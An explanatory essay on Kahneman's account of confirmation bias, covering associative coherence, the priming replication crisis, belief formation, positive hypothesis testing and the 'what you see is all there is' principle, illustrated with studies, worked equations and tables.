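# Kahneman's account of confirmation bias: associative coherence and "what you see is all there is"

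## Associative coherence: how the mind builds one consistent story

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, recall or interpret evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis one already has in mind. Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), an Israeli-American psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, explained it mostly without the common appeal to motive, the idea that people protect beliefs that flatter them or serve their side. He spent years studying errors of judgment with his colleague Amos Tversky. They attributed these errors to the ordinary workings of thought, whereas many social scientists of the 1970s blamed emotion. Kahneman set out that work, and much that came after it, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), a book for general readers. He argues there that most judgments begin as impressions whose origin people cannot trace, and that these impressions are usually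 sound but go wrong in predictable ways.

In *Of 2 Minds*, a magazine excerpt of the book's first chapter, Kahneman divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 runs automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of control. System 2 is effortful mental work that needs attention. People use System 1 to see that a woman in a photograph is angry, and System 2 to work out 17 × 24. In Kahneman's account, most beliefs start as System 1 impressions that people then endorse with little or no checking.

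Kahneman calls the two systems useful fictions. Neither corresponds to a particular part of the brain, and the labels explain nothing on their own. "System 2 calculates products," for example, describes mental arithmetic without explaining it. He keeps the names because readers find it easier to follow characters than lists of properties. His explanation relies on associative memory, the network of linked ideas in which activating one idea activates others.

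### Two words and a story

The book's chapter on associative memory starts with the words "bananas" and "vomit". In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, Kahneman (2011) described to an audience what happens just after someone reads them. The reader recoils slightly, makes a faint face of disgust and feels a little bad. Activation spreads from "vomit" to related words in memory, such as "sickness" and "hangover", and the reader now needs less of a stimulus to recognise them. This is an example of priming, in which one stimulus changes the response to a later one. Nothing on the page connects "bananas" and "vomit", but the reader treats vomit as an effect and looks for a cause, and bananas are the only candidate. The reader now has a causal story linking the two, and finds bananas unappealing for a while.

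These steps reinforce one another. Good Medicine's *Our minds work associatively* (2012) reproduces a passage from the book in which the word evokes memories, the memories evoke emotions, and the emotions show on the face. The expression then intensifies the feelings, which reinforce whatever ideas are compatible with them. Kahneman calls this outcome associative coherence. Activated ideas tend to strengthen one another and form a single consistent interpretation, while ideas that do not fit it fade.

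That fading removes ambiguity. Kahneman prints a shape that people read as a B among letters and as a 13 among numbers. Context also settles the meaning of "Ann approached the bank." According to LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, an earlier sentence about money or rivers determines which kind of bank readers understand it to be. Kahneman told his audience that both meanings may become active for an instant, but one quickly drops out. Because readers are unaware of making a choice, Kahneman (2011) infers that System 1 made it.

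Timing matters for confirmation bias because the mind chooses between competing readings before deliberate thought begins. A person then starts deliberating from the chosen reading, with no sign that there was another. Being careful at that point does not help much, because nothing looks doubtful.

People form an impression gradually as they read a description of someone, so the order of the details matters. In 1946 the social psychologist Solomon Asch gave participants lists of traits and asked what the person was like. In Kahneman's retelling, Alan is intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, while Ben has the same traits in reverse order, starting with envious. People think much better of Alan because the first traits create an impression that affects how they interpret the later ones. They may take stubbornness for principle in an intelligent man, but see intelligence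 as a threat in an envious one.

Kahneman treats this as a case of the halo effect, the tendency to like or dislike everything about a person, including things one has never observed. LitCharts relates that he noticed it in himself when marking exams, where his score for a student's first essay influenced how he read the next one. He began marking one essay for the whole class before starting on the next, without looking at the earlier scores. Each student's marks then varied wildly, and he found the job less comfortable. His old method had created some of the consistency he had seen in his students. He had no stake in any of them doing well, so this is a fairly pure example of an early belief affecting how someone judges later evidence without a motive.

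Carey Morewedge and Kahneman had already stated the theory more concisely for psychologists in *Associative Processes in Intuitive Judgment* (2010). They identify System 1 with the automatic operations of associative memory and derive the major biases of intuition from three features of it, including associative coherence and attribute substitution. In attribute substitution, a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Kahneman gives the example of Julie, who read fluently at four and is about to graduate from Yale. People predict her grade average by picking one about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is a very poor guide to college grades.

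The remaining feature is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. People use this ease as a cue in its own right. Some of the evidence comes from word triads, sets of three words that may or may not all be associated with a fourth, unstated word. *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* summarises earlier findings that people process the related triads faster and like them more. If people take ease and liking as signs of correctness, a story's coherence will be part of why they believe it.

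### Beliefs that adjust until they fit

"Ideas support one another" remains a metaphor until someone specifies how much, and in which direction. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer a version with arithmetic in it. Each belief, perception or feeling is a node. Its activation represents how strongly the person holds it, with negative values for disbelief. Positive links join ideas that go together and negative links join ideas that conflict. To find the coherence of the whole network, take each linked pair, multiply the two activations by the weight of the link, and add up the results:

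$$C = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations of two nodes and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between them. Activation runs both ways along every link, so a conclusion and the evidence for it can alter each other. The activations shift until the network settles in a state where no small change would raise $C$.

Simon and Read illustrate the idea with an old study by Esch. In its scenario, Bob thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob reads some poems, likes them so much that he tracks down the author to shake his hand, and finds that the author is Jim. Of Esch's participants, 46% expected Bob to think better of Jim, and 29% expected him to think worse of the poems. Most of the others resolved the conflict in another way, such as by having Bob doubt that Jim wrote them.

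We can work this by hand with four nodes and some made-up weights. Jim's dull conversation and the pleasure of the poems stay fixed at +1 because Bob has experienced them directly. "Jim is clever" ($J$) and "the poems are good" ($P$) can move between −1 and +1. Suppose the dull conversation counts against $J$ with weight −1 and the pleasure counts for $P$ with weight +2. Since Jim wrote the poems, $J$ and $P$ go together, with weight +3. Then $C = -J + 2P + 3JP$. The last column of the table swaps the strengths of the dull conversation and the pleasure, so that Bob's contempt outweighs his pleasure and $C = -2J + P + 3JP$.

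| Bob's view | $C$, pleasure stronger | $C$, contempt stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Jim stupid, poems good (where he starts) | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Jim clever, poems good | −1 + 2 + 3 = 4 | −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 |
| Jim stupid, poems lousy | 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Jim clever, poems lousy | −1 − 2 − 3 = −6 | −2 − 1 − 3 = −6 |

Bob's starting view is unstable in both columns, and the more weakly anchored belief flips. With the first set of weights, Bob starts at $J = -1$ and $P = 1$, and each step moves each belief by a quarter of the net push on it, never past ±1. Initially, the push on $J$ is $-1 + 3P = 2$, and the push on $P$ is $2 + 3J = -1$. After one step, $J$ has risen to −0.5 and $P$ has fallen to 0.75, so Bob briefly likes the poems less. After two steps, $J$ is at −0.19 and $P$ has risen back to 0.88. After five, both are at +1.

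Bob doesn't need to want a particular answer for this to happen. He could think better of Jim, which is a fair response to new evidence, or mark down the poems because of who wrote them, which is not. Both outcomes are coherent, so the arithmetic doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. For Simon and Read, bias occurs when a node or link that should not count outweighs the ones that should.

A modeller who can choose the weights freely can make the model reach either verdict, so a good fit after the fact is weak evidence for the theory. The theory also predicts that people's ratings of the evidence will drift towards their verdict as they reach it, which is harder to produce just by choosing the weights.

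In an experiment described by Simon et al. (2004), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon (1999) asked college students to decide a complex legal case. A company called Quest was suing a shareholder, Smith, for libel over rumours he had posted online. The students rated six disputed points in isolation, and again when they gave a verdict. Their ratings were nearly unrelated at first but had become correlated by the end. The correlation between answers on causation and on Smith's motive rose from −.06 to .55. The correlation between the eventual verdict and answers on whether the internet is more like a telephone system or a newspaper rose from −.03 to .68.

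In a later version, the experimenters described Smith either as a conscientious investor or as one who had ruined companies to buy them cheaply. The bad history led to more verdicts against him. It also shifted opinions on matters where his past had little or no logical bearing, such as how to read the company's bylaws. Participants did not notice their views shifting, just as people who see the B or the 13 do not notice the ambiguity. Simon and Read report that when people tried to recall their first ratings of the six arguments, they gave figures close to their final ones, even when accurate recall earned them money.

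### What the priming failures took away

Kahneman's chapter on associative memory drew heavily on other evidence, from behavioural priming, the claim that a passing stimulus changes what people do as well as which words they recognise. In his 2011 talk, he showed results from a British university kitchen with an honesty box, where people paid more for milk in weeks when the poster above the box showed eyes than when it showed flowers. He said he could not think of a bigger change in psychology in his lifetime than the discovery of such effects.

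In the best-known study, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996) had students unscramble sentences, some containing words associated with old age, and then timed the students as they walked down a corridor. In two runs of 30 students each, those who had seen the old-age words took about a second longer. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the test with 120 participants, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, with 50 participants, they varied what the experimenters expected, and the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it.

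Kahneman still believed the priming findings at this point. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls telling a former student not to attempt a replication, because she lacked Bargh's special skill and would fail, and he would still believe the original result. In 2012 he wrote to priming researchers to warn them of a looming train wreck. He proposed a "daisy chain" in which each laboratory would replicate a result from the next. The letter leaked to *Nature* within a week, and almost nobody took up the proposal. The researchers' reluctance eventually persuaded him that they doubted they could repeat their own findings.

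*Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (Ulrich Schimmack, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan, 2017) examined 31 studies from the articles that the chapter cited. All 31 had found the effect they tested for. But the median study had an estimated 57% chance of detecting its effect, so only about 18 would be expected to succeed, which suggests that failures went unreported. Kahneman replied that he had placed too much faith in underpowered studies, and he retracted the chapter.

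The evidence for semantic priming, the effect of a word on the recognition of related words, is still sound. David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt (1971) found that people confirmed that two strings of letters were both words about 85 milliseconds faster when the words were related, like "bread" and "butter", and psychologists have reproduced the effect many times since. This effect is all that the account needs for activation to spread from "vomit" to "sickness". The order effect on impressions also still stands, because Asch measured judgments of people rather than the effect of words on how someone walks, though his groups were small. The bodily effects in the banana example, such as a disgusted face deepening the disgust, are less certain, but the theory doesn't depend on them.

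Kahneman's own conviction is weak evidence here. "The evidence is gone, but the beliefs are still standing," he said in the 2022 lecture, and he could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result. He offered this as an example of his own belief perseverance. When the interviewer Joseph Walker, in *Daniel Kahneman*, asked which beliefs he would never give up, Kahneman called them tastes and said he had preferred holistic theories to "falsely precise" ones since he was 18. He formed that preference too early to have based it on priming studies, and it cannot replace the evidence they were supposed to provide.

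Better support comes from the experiments with legal cases and their successors, which Simon and Read list from laboratories in several countries. These experiments measure coherence directly, with ratings before and after. They support the division into two systems less strongly than the claim that beliefs adjust to fit one another unnoticed, because the participants were reasoning deliberately about a lawsuit. They also give participants all the evidence at the start, and Simon and Read largely set aside the question of which facts come to mind in the first place.

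## From coherence to confirmation: recall, belief and testing

The students in the libel case were given the disputed points, but outside the laboratory people have to remember their evidence, hear it from someone or look for it. Bias towards one answer can enter at any of these stages, before they weigh the evidence. Kahneman covers all three in a few paragraphs of the chapter on jumping to conclusions in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He attributes both recall and believing a statement on first hearing it to System 1, while doubting the statement takes System 2. Deliberately testing an idea also takes System 2, and he argues that this testing is biased towards confirming the idea too.

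### What a question brings to mind

In Kahneman's example of recall, the question "Is Sam friendly?" brings to mind different memories of Sam than "Is Sam unfriendly?" does. The word "friendly" activates memories of his friendly acts, much as "vomit" activates "sickness".

Suppose someone knows of ten friendly things Sam has done and ten unfriendly ones, and an act that matches the question is three times as likely to come to mind as one that doesn't. About three-quarters of the acts they recall will be friendly if they are asked whether Sam is friendly, but only about a quarter if they are asked whether he is unfriendly. This can happen even if they had no feelings or opinion about Sam beforehand. Kahneman expects the same effect in forecasts, so that people asked about a tsunami hitting California in the next thirty years will picture tsunamis and overestimate the chance of one.

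Kahneman cites no experiment for the Sam example, but Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor reported a similar one in *Testing Hypotheses About Other People* (1979). Their participants read about a week in the life of a woman called Jane, who was outgoing on some occasions and shy on others. Two days later, some judged whether she would suit a job selling property, and others whether she would suit one as a research librarian. Each group reported more of the facts that fitted the job they were asked about. Because the participants were searching their memories deliberately, the result is good evidence that a question steers recall, but weaker evidence that System 1 alone produces this effect.

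### Believing first, doubting later

Kahneman relied for the claim about belief on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who had revived an idea of Baruch Spinoza's. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already meant accepting it, and that rejecting it was an extra step. Descartes, by contrast, thought a person could hold an idea in mind neutrally and then judge it true or false.

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare the two views to two ways of labelling books in a library. Labelling only the fiction, as in Spinoza's view, takes less work than labelling every book, but a new novel that hasn't been labelled yet will be mistaken for nonfiction. If Spinoza was right, people who are interrupted while judging a sentence should mistake false sentences for true ones, but not true ones for false.

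To test this, they told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words. Sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen for eight seconds each, usually followed after a pause by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In Kahneman's retelling, participants hold digits in memory instead. Afterwards the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

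| Sentence and answer | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence, called false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentence, called true | 21% | 33% |
| True sentence, called true | 55% | 58% |
| True sentence, called false | 22% | 17% |

Interruption harmed memory for the false sentences only. A habit of guessing "true" does not explain this, because when students mistook a new sentence for one they had seen, they called it false more often (8%) than true (3%). But the experiment was small, with only two interrupted false sentences per student. The rise in false sentences remembered as true, from 21% to 33%, comes to about eight answers in total and falls just short of conventional significance (p = .067). The evidence is stronger for the fall in correct answers, from 55% to 35%.

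In a second experiment, 20 women watched men smile on videotape and learned whether each man's happiness was real or fake. Interruption cut correct identification of the fake smiles from 65% to 35%, even when the women knew beforehand that a smile was fake. In a third, students who had merely speed-read a false statement about an invented animal, the glark, were later more likely to judge it true.

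Gilbert and colleagues chose nonsense words so that the students could not rely on what they already knew. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note in *You don't have to believe* that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from invented facts of this sort. This matters because in real life people usually know something about the subject of what they hear.

In *Believe It or Not*, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) suspected that people struggled to remember the false sentences as false because knowing they were false told people so little. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor still leaves someone with no idea what a twyrin is, whereas learning that a person does not own a television tells them something about that person. When Hasson's group used sentences that were informative if false, interrupting people no longer impaired their memory that the sentences were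 false.

Plausibility also affects which mistakes people make. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, and the pattern reversed when the claims were implausible. Vorms's group published the full, preregistered study in 2022. It found that people who were interrupted treated implausible claims as false.

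That is awkward for the strong form of the theory, because a sentence is plausible or implausible only in light of a person's background beliefs, and Mandelbaum (2014) argued that belief formation at first ignores them. Porot and Mandelbaum still defend the theory in *Belief*, citing broader evidence. People rate a sentence as truer when it has been repeated, even "The Earth is a perfect square". In another study by Gilbert's group, details marked as false in a crime report still altered the prison sentences that distracted participants recommended. Porot and Mandelbaum hold that people accept claims by default and reject them through a separate, effortful process. They acknowledge in a footnote that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject claims quickly.

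The footnote offers a way to accommodate the results on plausibility, but if rejection can be that quick, it becomes hard to tell a claim that someone accepted for an instant from one they never accepted. One way to look for the difference is to check whether a passing idea affects a person's other beliefs. *Illusory implications* tests whether exposure to a statement also changes how true people find other statements that bear on it, and concludes that incidental exposure can induce beliefs. By contrast, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* reviews experiments in which people reject false information spontaneously.

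Kahneman's claim that we "will believe almost anything" when System 2 is busy is too strong, but his account of confirmation bias doesn't depend on it and may be better without it. A mind that accepted everything at first would accept claims against its existing views as readily as claims that support them, which is gullibility rather than confirmation bias. If people sort claims by plausibility from the start, their existing beliefs influence which claims they accept, and this is much closer to confirmation bias.

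### Positive tests and the 2-4-6 task

The bias described so far comes from not thinking hard enough, but in Kahneman's account deliberate thinking also favors confirmation. People test a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a "yes", which is called positive testing. He describes this as a search for confirming evidence, contrary to the advice of philosophers of science to try to refute one's ideas.

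In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) named the positive test strategy and disputed that description. A positive test can come back "no", which refutes the hypothesis, and they ask how often this will happen.

Let $H$ be the cases the hypothesis covers and $T$ the cases the true rule covers. The hypothesis is wrong if any case lies in one set but not the other. A positive test picks a case from $H$ and refutes the hypothesis with probability $P(\text{not } T \mid H)$. A negative test picks a case from outside $H$ and refutes it with probability $P(T \mid \text{not } H)$.

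Suppose a doctor thinks that certain risk factors identify exactly who will get a disease. Among 1,000 people, 100 have the risk factors, 100 will get the disease, and 50 are in both groups. If the doctor follows up someone with the risk factors, there is a 50% chance that this person stays healthy, which would refute the hypothesis. If the doctor follows up someone without them, the chance that this person gets the disease, which would also refute it, is 50 in 900, or 5.6%. Both groups contain 50 refuting cases, but the group without the risk factors is nine times as large.

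More generally, when $H$ and $T$ are the same size and each covers a share $p$ of all cases,

$$\frac{P(\text{not } T \mid H)}{P(T \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here $p$ is 0.1 and the ratio is 9. Positive tests are better at finding a refutation whenever $p$ is below one half. Klayman and Ha think this is true of most real questions, since people usually want to explain fairly rare things, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. So someone who follows Karl Popper's advice to seek refutations will often do best with positive tests.

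The advantage depends on how the two sets overlap, as these made-up cases out of 1,000 show.

| Situation | $H$ | $T$ | In both | Positive test refutes | Negative test refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare property, partial overlap | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Hypothesis too narrow | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0% | 11.1% |
| Hypothesis too broad | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Common property, partial overlap | 900 | 900 | 850 | 5.6% | 50% |

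Peter Wason's 1960 experiment illustrates a hypothesis that is too narrow. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many people think of "increasing by 2" and try 6, 8, 10. The answer is yes, as it is for every triple that goes up by 2, because the true rule is "increasing numbers". $H$ lies wholly inside $T$, so $P(\text{not } T \mid H) = 0$ and no number of positive tests can refute the guess. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have exposed the mistake, but participants often grew quite confident after only positive tests.

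Even testing random triples would have worked better. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, only one of them increasing, so a triple drawn at random from a large range has about a one in six chance of fitting Wason's rule but not the participant's, "increasing by 2". Ten random triples would have about an 84% chance of refuting the participant's rule.

Wason built this trap into the task. Ordinary life contains similar traps, and people usually can't tell when they are in one. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television is the way to advertise, when any visual medium would work. Every television campaign succeeds, and the manufacturer never learns that magazines would have succeeded too.

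Besides a negative test, another kind of positive test can reveal cases the hypothesis misses. It starts from cases where the answer is already known to be yes and checks whether the hypothesis covers them. The doctor could look at the 100 people who got the disease and find that 50 of them lacked the risk factors. The manufacturer could look at rivals' successful campaigns. Wason's participants had only one known case, the triple he had given them.

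In a version by Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980), the experimenters labelled triples "DAX" if they fitted the rule and "MED" if they didn't. Participants treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on each. They used even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often.

Positive testing is therefore sensible when the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. It also suits someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, such as an employer who would rather miss a good applicant than hire a bad one. It misleads when the hypothesis is too narrow, and it is risky when missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, as with an infectious disease.

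It also differs from what happens with Sam. A doctor who picks a patient by risk factor doesn't yet know how the case will turn out, so the result can be a surprise. Someone who recalls Sam's friendly acts has picked them because they were friendly, so this person learns very little from finding that they were. Forgetting that difference is an example of selection neglect, the failure to allow for how one's evidence was selected.

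### Whose conclusion is it?

On this account, the bias favours whichever idea is in mind. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber disagree, arguing in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for judging what others say. Someone making a case gains by finding support for it, and can leave the objections to the listener. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect a "myside" bias instead, which favours the reasoner's own position. They agree with Klayman and Ha that positive testing is a useful shortcut, and don't count it as a bias of reasoning.

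Their best evidence is that people readily think of counterexamples to claims they reject, such as an opponent's. If questions only called up matching memories, people would think of support for the claim instead.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and others had participants solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument.

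Kahneman's account could partly explain why people favour their own opinions even without any wish to win. A belief someone already holds is one of the active ideas, and often a strongly anchored one, so objections to a rival claim cohere with it and support for the rival does not. Trouche's result doesn't settle whether participants were defending their side or staying consistent with what they took to be their view, because the experimenters had also led them to think that they had originally given a different answer. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give people a side before they had any belief, and keep the evidence they saw the same.

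Porot and Mandelbaum allow for both. People readily drop the belief that the Amazon is the longest river when they see evidence that the Nile is longer, but they resist evidence against beliefs that are central to their sense of self. A theory based on defending one's side explains this resistance well, but it explains less about the many beliefs nobody cares about defending, such as which coffee shops are open.

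Kahneman later gave a larger role to the conclusion a person starts with. In *Noise* (2021), he, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish "excessive coherence", in which people form an impression quickly and are slow to change it, from "conclusion biases", in which they start out leaning towards an answer. They class both confirmation bias and desirability bias as conclusion biases. In confirmation bias, people select evidence for what they already believe, and in desirability bias, for what they wish were true. These definitions keep motive out of confirmation bias, but the classification also separates it from the coherence that Kahneman had used to explain it in 2011.

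The 2011 book already described System 2 as often more an apologist for System 1's feelings than a critic of them, according to Gleb_Tsiupursky's reader's summary, *Thinking, Fast and Slow, by Daniel Kahneman*. Kahneman made the point more broadly in his 2022 lecture: "People believe the reasons because they believe in the conclusion." He said that in politics and religion the conclusion comes mainly from the people we love and trust, though he denied that we consciously decide to conform. The Sam example leaves out this social cause.

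He also thought that beliefs persist without social pressure, and cited experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them they had done well or badly, then said the feedback had been a mix-up. Those told they had done well still believed they were unusually empathetic, which vanity could explain. But those told they had done badly also kept their low opinion of themselves, even though they had good reason to want to give it up.

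## What you see is all there is: missing evidence and confidence

Someone who recalls mostly friendly things about Sam could still avoid a mistake by remembering that the question brought those things to mind, and that there are probably others. Kahneman thinks people seldom do this. Instead, they judge from the information at hand as if nothing were missing, a habit he calls "what you see is all there is", or WYSIATI. "See" includes what people recall. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he writes that associative memory represents only the ideas that are active at the moment. A fact that someone knows but does not retrieve therefore has no more influence than one they never learned.

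Kahneman gives the example of an invented woman, Mindik, who is described as intelligent and strong. When asked whether she will be a good leader, most readers think "yes" before they ask what else they would need to know about a leader, even though the next two adjectives could be "corrupt" and "cruel".

WYSIATI combines two claims. The first is that people make no allowance for missing evidence because it does not come to mind. The second is that confidence depends much more on how well the available evidence fits together than on its amount or quality. Either claim could be true without the other. A person might remember that evidence is missing and still feel sure, or forget about it and feel unsure because the available evidence conflicts.

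People can also overlook evidence they already have, as Kahneman learned when he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment. After a year's work, each member wrote down how long they expected the rest to take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked one member, Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but had not thought to use it. The team carried on, and the book took another eight years.

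Everyone in that room wanted the book finished, so wishful thinking could also explain the first estimates. Experiments can rule out that explanation by testing people who have no stake in the answer.

### One side of a lawsuit

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave about 140 students six short legal cases. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested because he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. His lawyer called the arrest intimidation, while the store's lawyer pointed out that the union contract allowed the store to restrict visits by union representatives. The lawyers added no facts to the background description, so a reader who saw one argument could have worked out much of the other.

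Some students read both sides. The others read only the background or only one side, and the experimenters reminded them of this with each case. All the students predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, would favour the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

| What the student read | Predicted votes for plaintiff | Width of range | Average error in votes |
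|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students who knew only one side had more to be unsure about, so their ranges should have been wider. Instead they were narrower, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1. The difference was small, but it appeared again when 203 students watched actors deliver the lawyers' speeches on video (7.9 against 8.6).

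The background-only row helps to separate the effect of coherence from the effect of quantity. Adding one side's arguments to the background narrowed the range slightly, and students who had both sides gave the widest ranges. These differences are too small to be strong evidence alone, but Brenner and colleagues cite older studies with a similar pattern. Stuart Oskamp (1965) found that people became more confident as they received further information that mostly agreed with what they had, though their accuracy hardly changed. When people predicting a baseball team's season learned conflicting facts, such as good pitching and poor hitting, their ranges generally widened. So more evidence can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether it fits what people already have.

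In a final experiment, half of the students first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering this question cut the gap between predictions from the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they had not dismissed the other side. Without the question, most had apparently not given it much thought. When asked directly, 60% also said that seeing both sides would make them more confident, but the ranges in the earlier experiments showed the opposite.

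Those students knew that they had half the case, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, did not tell participants that anything was missing. They had 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side.

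People who read only half the arguments rated their information as adequate, and themselves as competent to decide, just as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Among those who read only the case for merging, 88% favoured it, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who read only the case against.

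The adequacy scale is a blunt measure because it covered whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy as well as sufficient, and half an article can be most of those things. The follow-up is more informative. Some of the half-informed participants went on to read the missing arguments, and Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to stick to their first recommendation. About a third changed it, enough to bring both groups close to the control group, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. The participants had no attachment to either school and had disagreed mainly because they had read different arguments.

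A little knowledge may also affect whether people look for more. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), a small amount of medical information made people substantially overconfident when they diagnosed illnesses from symptoms. When they had to go through all the evidence, they were less accurate than people who had received either no medical information or a fuller version. That difference disappeared when participants could stop whenever they liked. The paper suggests that partial knowledge matters mainly because it affects confidence, which influences how willing people are to seek more information.

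### Four numbers seen, two unseen

None of these studies shows directly whether people fail to think of missing evidence or think of it but don't know how to allow for it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2020) used a task that could distinguish the two. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and Enke paid participants for accurately estimating the average of the six.

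Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side of that guess, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. So someone who guessed "above" could work out that any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70.

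In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. The best estimate counts each of them as 70:

$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6}=\frac{520+140}{6}=110$$

The four visible numbers average 130 (520/4). The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group where the computer displayed each hidden number as 70 or 130, depending on its side.

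To compare tasks, Enke measured how far each answer lay along the line from the correct estimate to the average of the visible numbers:

$$\text{neglect}=\frac{\text{answer}-\text{correct estimate}}{\text{visible average}-\text{correct estimate}}$$

An answer of 120 gives (120 − 110)/(130 − 110) = 0.5. Over all eight tasks, the average was 0.49.

A score of one half could mean that people remember the hidden numbers but handle them badly. Someone who treats the two hidden numbers as ordinary draws, and so counts each as 100, gets (520 + 200)/6 = 120. Enke checked this with a version in which the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show. Counting each hidden number as 100 is correct in that version, so people who reason this way should make no error. Neglect was about as common as before, and many participants again averaged only the numbers they could see.

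Individual answers were also split in a way the median doesn't show. Across the main version and two variants, 60% of participants most often gave either the correct estimate or the plain average of the visible numbers. Only 53% followed a stable rule from task to task, and 87% of those consistently gave exactly the correct estimate or exactly the plain average. Hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. The less consistent participants leaned towards neglect, with an average score of 0.35.

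Whether people corrected for the hidden numbers depended partly on how hard the rest of the calculation was. In a simple version, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were all 70 but the high ones were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. After a high first number, any hidden number had to be 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy. A participant might see 130 four times in the simple version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one. Median neglect was zero in the simple version and about 0.3 higher in the complex one, even though people spent longer on the complex tasks. Enke attributes this to people being less likely to ask what is missing when they are busy with arithmetic.

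Enke also added an on-screen hint telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they could not see. Median neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3. Overall, the hint removed about half of the error, although it gave participants no new information. Nearly 80% of those Enke asked could work out the average of the numbers above or below 100, so most had the skill to make the correction. The remaining error suggests that some people found the logic of selection hard.

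### Confirmation without a preferred answer

The final estimates of Enke's participants leaned towards their first guess, which they had based on one random number. Their estimates were too high when that guess was high and too low when it was low. In a task where the first number was 50, the correct estimate was about 97 and the median answer was 90. Participants had no reason to prefer high or low averages, and the error cost them money.

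It also differs from what happened in the libel experiments, where people's ratings of the evidence shifted towards their verdict. People who average the visible numbers treat each of them fairly but fail to account for the missing evidence. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so checking the visible evidence more carefully would not help.

Here, a computer selected the evidence. In other cases, a leading question, a run of positive tests or a circle of like-minded friends can have the same effect. WYSIATI explains why people fail to correct for one-sided evidence, though it does not make the evidence one-sided. One-sided evidence and WYSIATI together produce confirmation bias without a motive.

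The same data show that WYSIATI is a common default that people can override. Many of Enke's participants allowed for the hidden numbers exactly, and more did so when the sum was easier or they were given a hint about the hidden numbers. Kahneman's claim that System 1 cannot allow for information it does not have may still be true of first impressions.

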